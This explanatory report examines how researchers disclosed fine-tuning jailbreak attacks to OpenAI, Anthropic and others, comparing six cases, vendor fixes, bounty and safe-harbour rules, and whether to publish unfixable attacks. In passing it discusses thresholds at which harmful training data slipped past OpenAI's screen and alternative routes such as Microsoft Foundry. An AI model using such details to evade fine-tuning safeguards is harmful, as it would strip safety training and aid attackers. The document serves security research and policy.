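Microsoft's service matters most here because it offers some of the same models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's Foundry blog, gives its terms. Customers who had started tuning GPT-4o there by 31 March 2026 could continue until at least the end of September, and their models will run until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI switches off its own. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft promised to keep tuned models available for a year after training ends. Microsoft may have changed these terms since February.

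An attacker whom OpenAI turned away in May could therefore have tried to jailbreak GPT-4.1 through Microsoft. It is unclear how well the known attacks would work there, because most published tests of OpenAI's models used OpenAI's own API, and Microsoft runs its own checks. A researcher could use Foundry to test whether GPT-4.1 itself is still easy to jailbreak, but not to test OpenAI's defences.

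Sawers wrote in May 2026 that Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning to business customers, but Sawers did not list the models or the safeguards. The table's information on safeguards comes from FAR AI's tests a year earlier, and either company could have tightened its checks since then.

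## What notification achieved, compared across the cases

Researchers told OpenAI about at least four of the six attacks before publishing them. The table shows how they did so and what is known about the results.

| Attack | Who was told, and how | Notice before publication | What the researchers withheld | Known change by the vendor | Re-tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, October 2023 | OpenAI, informally | Less than 44 days | Test requests (at first) and openly harmful training data | None announced; stricter data screen for GPT-4 by December 2023 | Simple versions failed on GPT-4o in 2025; longer training on the persona data still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
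| Zhan and colleagues, GPT-4, November 2023 | OpenAI, through red-teaming | Unknown | Unknown | Filter for some harmful prompts | Conflicting |
| Halawi and colleagues, GPT-4, June 2024 | OpenAI, through its red-teaming programme | More than 90 days | Unknown, but not the codes | None announced | Both codes still worked in October 2025 |
| Murphy and colleagues, models from three vendors, October 2024 to July 2025 | "Some affected companies"; names and channel unknown | Unknown | Little; they released datasets and test tools | None announced | Worked on newer models in the group's own tests; no independent re-test known |
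| *No, of Course I Can!*, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, February 2025 | OpenAI, by direct report and bug bounty; Anthropic, by direct report | Six weeks at most for OpenAI, little more than three for Anthropic | Unknown, but not the method | None announced | Worked on GPT-4.1 in a study published in October 2025; unknown for Claude |
| Davies and colleagues, GPT-4o, February 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Questions about explosives | None announced | None known |

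More notice did not lead to a better fix in these cases. Halawi and colleagues gave the longest known warning, yet both of their codes still worked 16 months after publication. Only Zhan and colleagues described a specific change that followed their report. How hard each attack was to block probably explains this better than the length of the notice. Zhan and colleagues had uploaded openly harmful text, which OpenAI could catch by tightening its existing screen, while blocking the private codes required a new kind of defence.

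It is also impossible to separate the effect of private notice from that of publication, because OpenAI's staff could read the papers. A fair comparison would need similar attacks that researchers published without telling the vendor first. Li and colleagues' October 2025 attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 comes close, because they planned to tell OpenAI only after publication. But nobody appears to have re-tested it since.

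Notification seems to work better when the vendor can correct the base model. FAR AI's report on harmful persuasion, described in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, concerned default models, with no special attack. Ordinary safety training could address that problem, and newer models did improve. That remedy doesn't work for attacks that undo safety training.

### Four accounts of OpenAI's data screen

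The column of vendor changes is mostly empty because outsiders can't see OpenAI's defences. They don't even agree on the rule its data screen used to reject files.

| Account | Rule for rejecting a file | Flagged examples that could pass in a file of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, June 2024 | Any flagged example | 0 |
| OpenAI's guide, quoted by Davies and colleagues, February 2025 | "Too many" violations | Not stated |
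| *No, of Course I Can!*, February 2025 | More than 15% of examples blocked (an assumption) | 75 |
| Li and colleagues, October 2025 | Any flagged example | 0 |

The insurer's file, with eight flagged exchanges, would fail under the strictest rule and pass easily under the 15% rule.

The evidence for the strict rule is weak. Halawi and colleagues uploaded an unencoded file that consisted almost entirely of flagged examples, so it would have failed under any of these rules. Li and colleagues reported that OpenAI blocked their early attempts but did not say how many examples it had flagged. Neither group described a file that failed because of a single flag.

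Kazdan and colleagues needed a limit for their experiments and chose 15% based on OpenAI's statement that too many violations would stop a job, not on a measurement. Their results are loosely consistent with that figure. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged about 14% of their persona data, which OpenAI accepted, and 90% of their openly harmful data, which OpenAI blocked. If OpenAI's screen worked like the public tool, its limit could have been anywhere between those two figures.

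OpenAI's screening probably did not work like the public tool, which flagged about a tenth of an ordinary public dataset. Murphy and colleagues found that datasets consistently got through only when openly harmful examples made up about 2% or less. This suggests that OpenAI set a limit well below 15% and used a classifier that raises fewer false alarms than the public tool. The finding also counts against the strict rule, at least until July 2025, when they published. OpenAI could have adopted a stricter rule after that, before Li and colleagues ran their tests.

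Besides too many violations, the guide gave a second ground for rejecting a dataset, that it "attempts to create model outputs that violate OpenAI's usage policies", which doesn't depend on the number of violations. OpenAI might therefore have tolerated several mild violations but rejected a file for one grave example. Researchers who uploaded different material would then have seen different rules applied.

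An outsider could look for the limit by uploading files with more and more violations, but that would mean repeatedly breaking OpenAI's policies, and Kazdan and colleagues noted that OpenAI can restrict an account after repeated suspicious activity. OpenAI had a good reason not to publish the limit, since attackers would have stayed just below it. But it could have published the dates on which it changed the screen. This would have revealed little to attackers and might have explained why the two re-tests of the GPT-4 data from Zhan and colleagues disagreed.

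### Where researchers can report attacks in 2026

OpenAI paid a bounty for a fine-tuning attack in February 2025, but a similar report might not qualify for the safety bounty it opened to the public on 25 March 2026. That programme is for AI safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) lists hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks and doesn't mention fine-tuning. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

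Some fine-tuning attacks fit that exception better than others. Kazdan and colleagues could have proposed a specific fix, which was for OpenAI to reject training files full of refusals followed by answers, but Davies and colleagues had none to offer. The programme is therefore least likely to reward reports of the weaknesses that are hardest to fix.

OpenAI offers more in a private programme for biological risks, with up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful requests (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The July announcement limited testing after 27 July to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI's guide does not list as available for fine-tuning, so a fine-tuning attack is unlikely to qualify.

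OpenAI's policy is also not to create entries for jailbreaks or policy bypasses in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and it refers researchers to other channels. A CVE entry usually identifies the affected product and often links to a fix. Without one, outsiders have to repeat an attack to learn whether it still works.

Anthropic's main bounty is for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The bounty policy excludes jailbreaks but lists an email address for reporting them, and Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists a different address for these reports. Anthropic has also run narrower bounties. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced one for finding universal jailbreaks against classifiers that the company had not yet deployed.

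In 2026 Anthropic opened another channel for reporting jailbreaks, this one covering those that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unusually open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for such jailbreaks. The scale adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's draft describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model, which seems to leave out fine-tuning. But Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's rating if it has no near-term fix. A vendor that did the same for fine-tuning attacks would treat the one by Davies and colleagues as more serious because it is hard to fix,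 whereas under OpenAI's exception the lack of a fix counts against it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google has feedback buttons and a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that submitting the form does not guarantee any action. Google did change its training settings after the report from Labunets and colleagues, so excluding jailbreaks does not stop it from fixing other flaws in a fine-tuning service.

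Confidentiality rules can make these channels less useful to everyone except the vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that bar participants in Anthropic's private bounty from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, even after they are resolved. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another vendor whose models have the same weakness. This matters for fine-tuning because two of the six attacks worked on models from more than one company.

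Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company might ignore a report because a written record of the risk could later help someone sue it for negligence. They point out that OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 to limit liability for mass harm from AI, although it later retreated. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that liability concerns explain any particular failure to reply, which could also be due to an overworked safety team.

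### Legal protection for researchers

Testing whether a model will give harmful answers usually breaks the vendor's usage policy. Security researchers often rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, has drafted a version for AI research that its customers can adopt.

HackerOne's wording protects research whose results are used mainly to make an AI system, or the people who use it, safer. It may not protect someone who withholds findings until paid, damages systems unnecessarily or copies a model to build a competing product. A company's promise covers only its own systems, so a researcher who attacked Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud would need both Amazon and Anthropic to promise protection.

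It is unclear how much protection Anthropic offers for this kind of research. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's former disclosure programme lists the general safe harbour as active but leaves the entry for the AI safe harbour blank. Under its current bounty policy, Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow its rules acted in good faith, but it reserves the final decision. Jailbreaks are outside that bounty, so a researcher who reports one by email can't be sure that the presumption applies.

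OpenAI welcomes responsible vulnerability research in its disclosure policy, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that safe harbours may not clearly cover jailbreaks when the usual security channels exclude them. None of the six groups appears to have reported a legal threat, but several had some form of cooperation with the vendor, and an independent researcher without it would have less reason to feel safe.

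Losing an account may be the more practical risk, especially when researchers re-test an attack, because they have to upload data that the vendor has already called unsafe. Joining a red-teaming programme largely removes this risk, and it also lets the vendor choose who tests its defences.

### Proposals for shared reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to accept reports all year and publish the criteria by which they grade them. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals, because a company that grades reports about its own models has an incentive to play them down. In the longer term, they propose a clearing-house that would take a single report, grade it, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies. It would give the companies a limited time to fix the problem, then help the researcher publish.

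Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities took a first step towards an AI version by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. Companies don't have to respond to these reports.

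A clearing-house would have helped in several of the six cases. Kazdan and colleagues reported the same attack to OpenAI and Anthropic separately, almost three weeks apart, and the public doesn't know which companies heard about jailbreak-tuning. A clearing-house would also publish how long each company takes to fix a flaw. That figure would mean little for fine-tuning attacks unless someone first decided whether blocking the reported dataset counts as a fix.

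### Whether to publish an attack that nobody can fully fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn against posting a powerful jailbreak openly, because criminals could use it until the vendor fixes it. If the vendor has no complete fix, they may be able to use it indefinitely. Publication can also make a jailbreak more severe on Anthropic's draft severity scale, which gives a public technique the highest score for how easily attackers can find it and gives zero to one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential.

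Halawi and colleagues replied that the weakness exists whether or not anyone reports it. Restricted access limited the immediate risk in June 2024, but in August OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to every paying developer. Researchers can choose to publish while access is restricted, but they can't stop the vendor from expanding it later.

Other researchers argued that a warning is useful even without a patch. Kazdan and colleagues published partly to warn model providers other than OpenAI and Anthropic, which they had notified privately. Davies and colleagues wanted to keep vendors from relying on defences with known limits.

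Murphy and colleagues went further, arguing that before a company releases a model that customers can fine-tune, it should show that the model could not cause severe harm even if all its safeguards failed. Their paper *Illusory Safety* recommended measuring what a model can do both before and after safety training. These recommendations are a strong reply to the objection about unfixable attacks, because the company can still decide not to offer fine-tuning of a dangerous model. To make that decision, it needs to know that the attack works, but it does not necessarily need the data to repeat it.

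Publication has also helped people who build defences and people who write policy. Egler and colleagues, for example, tested their auditing agent on published attacks. The Stanford HAI policy brief by Henderson and colleagues used the early findings to question OpenAI's argument that models such as GPT-3.5 were not high-risk if their providers excluded dangerous uses and took reasonable precautions. The brief is evidence that publication informed the policy debate, but not that it changed any law.

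How much harm publication does depends on what a jailbroken model adds to an attacker's abilities. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues thought models could already cause harm, but not harm very different from existing threats. By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were citing reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trained members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks. Gleave, who worked on both publications, had favoured publishing in 2023, partly because the attacks had not yet caused large harms, but that reason is weaker now.

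The researchers differed on how much they could publish as a warning without also instructing attackers. Murphy and colleagues released their training data so that vendors could test their own services, but cautioned that public tests of the most extreme harms could guide criminals. Li and colleagues withheld their harmful samples and trigger but planned to release their code. Telling OpenAI only after publication was hard to justify by the arguments for either approach, since it gave the company no time to respond before attackers could read the work.

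Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements protect full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or after a set period. The time limit would stop a vendor from keeping a weakness secret indefinitely by failing to fix it.

But a general description often doesn't give independent researchers enough detail to re-test an attack. Egler and colleagues could show that the bounty-winning attack still worked on GPT-4.1 because Kazdan and colleagues had published enough to rebuild the training data. An attacker could have rebuilt it too. A clearing-house could avoid this risk by holding the data privately, repeating the attack after each supposed fix and publishing only the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not include such re-tests in the functions they propose for a clearing-house.
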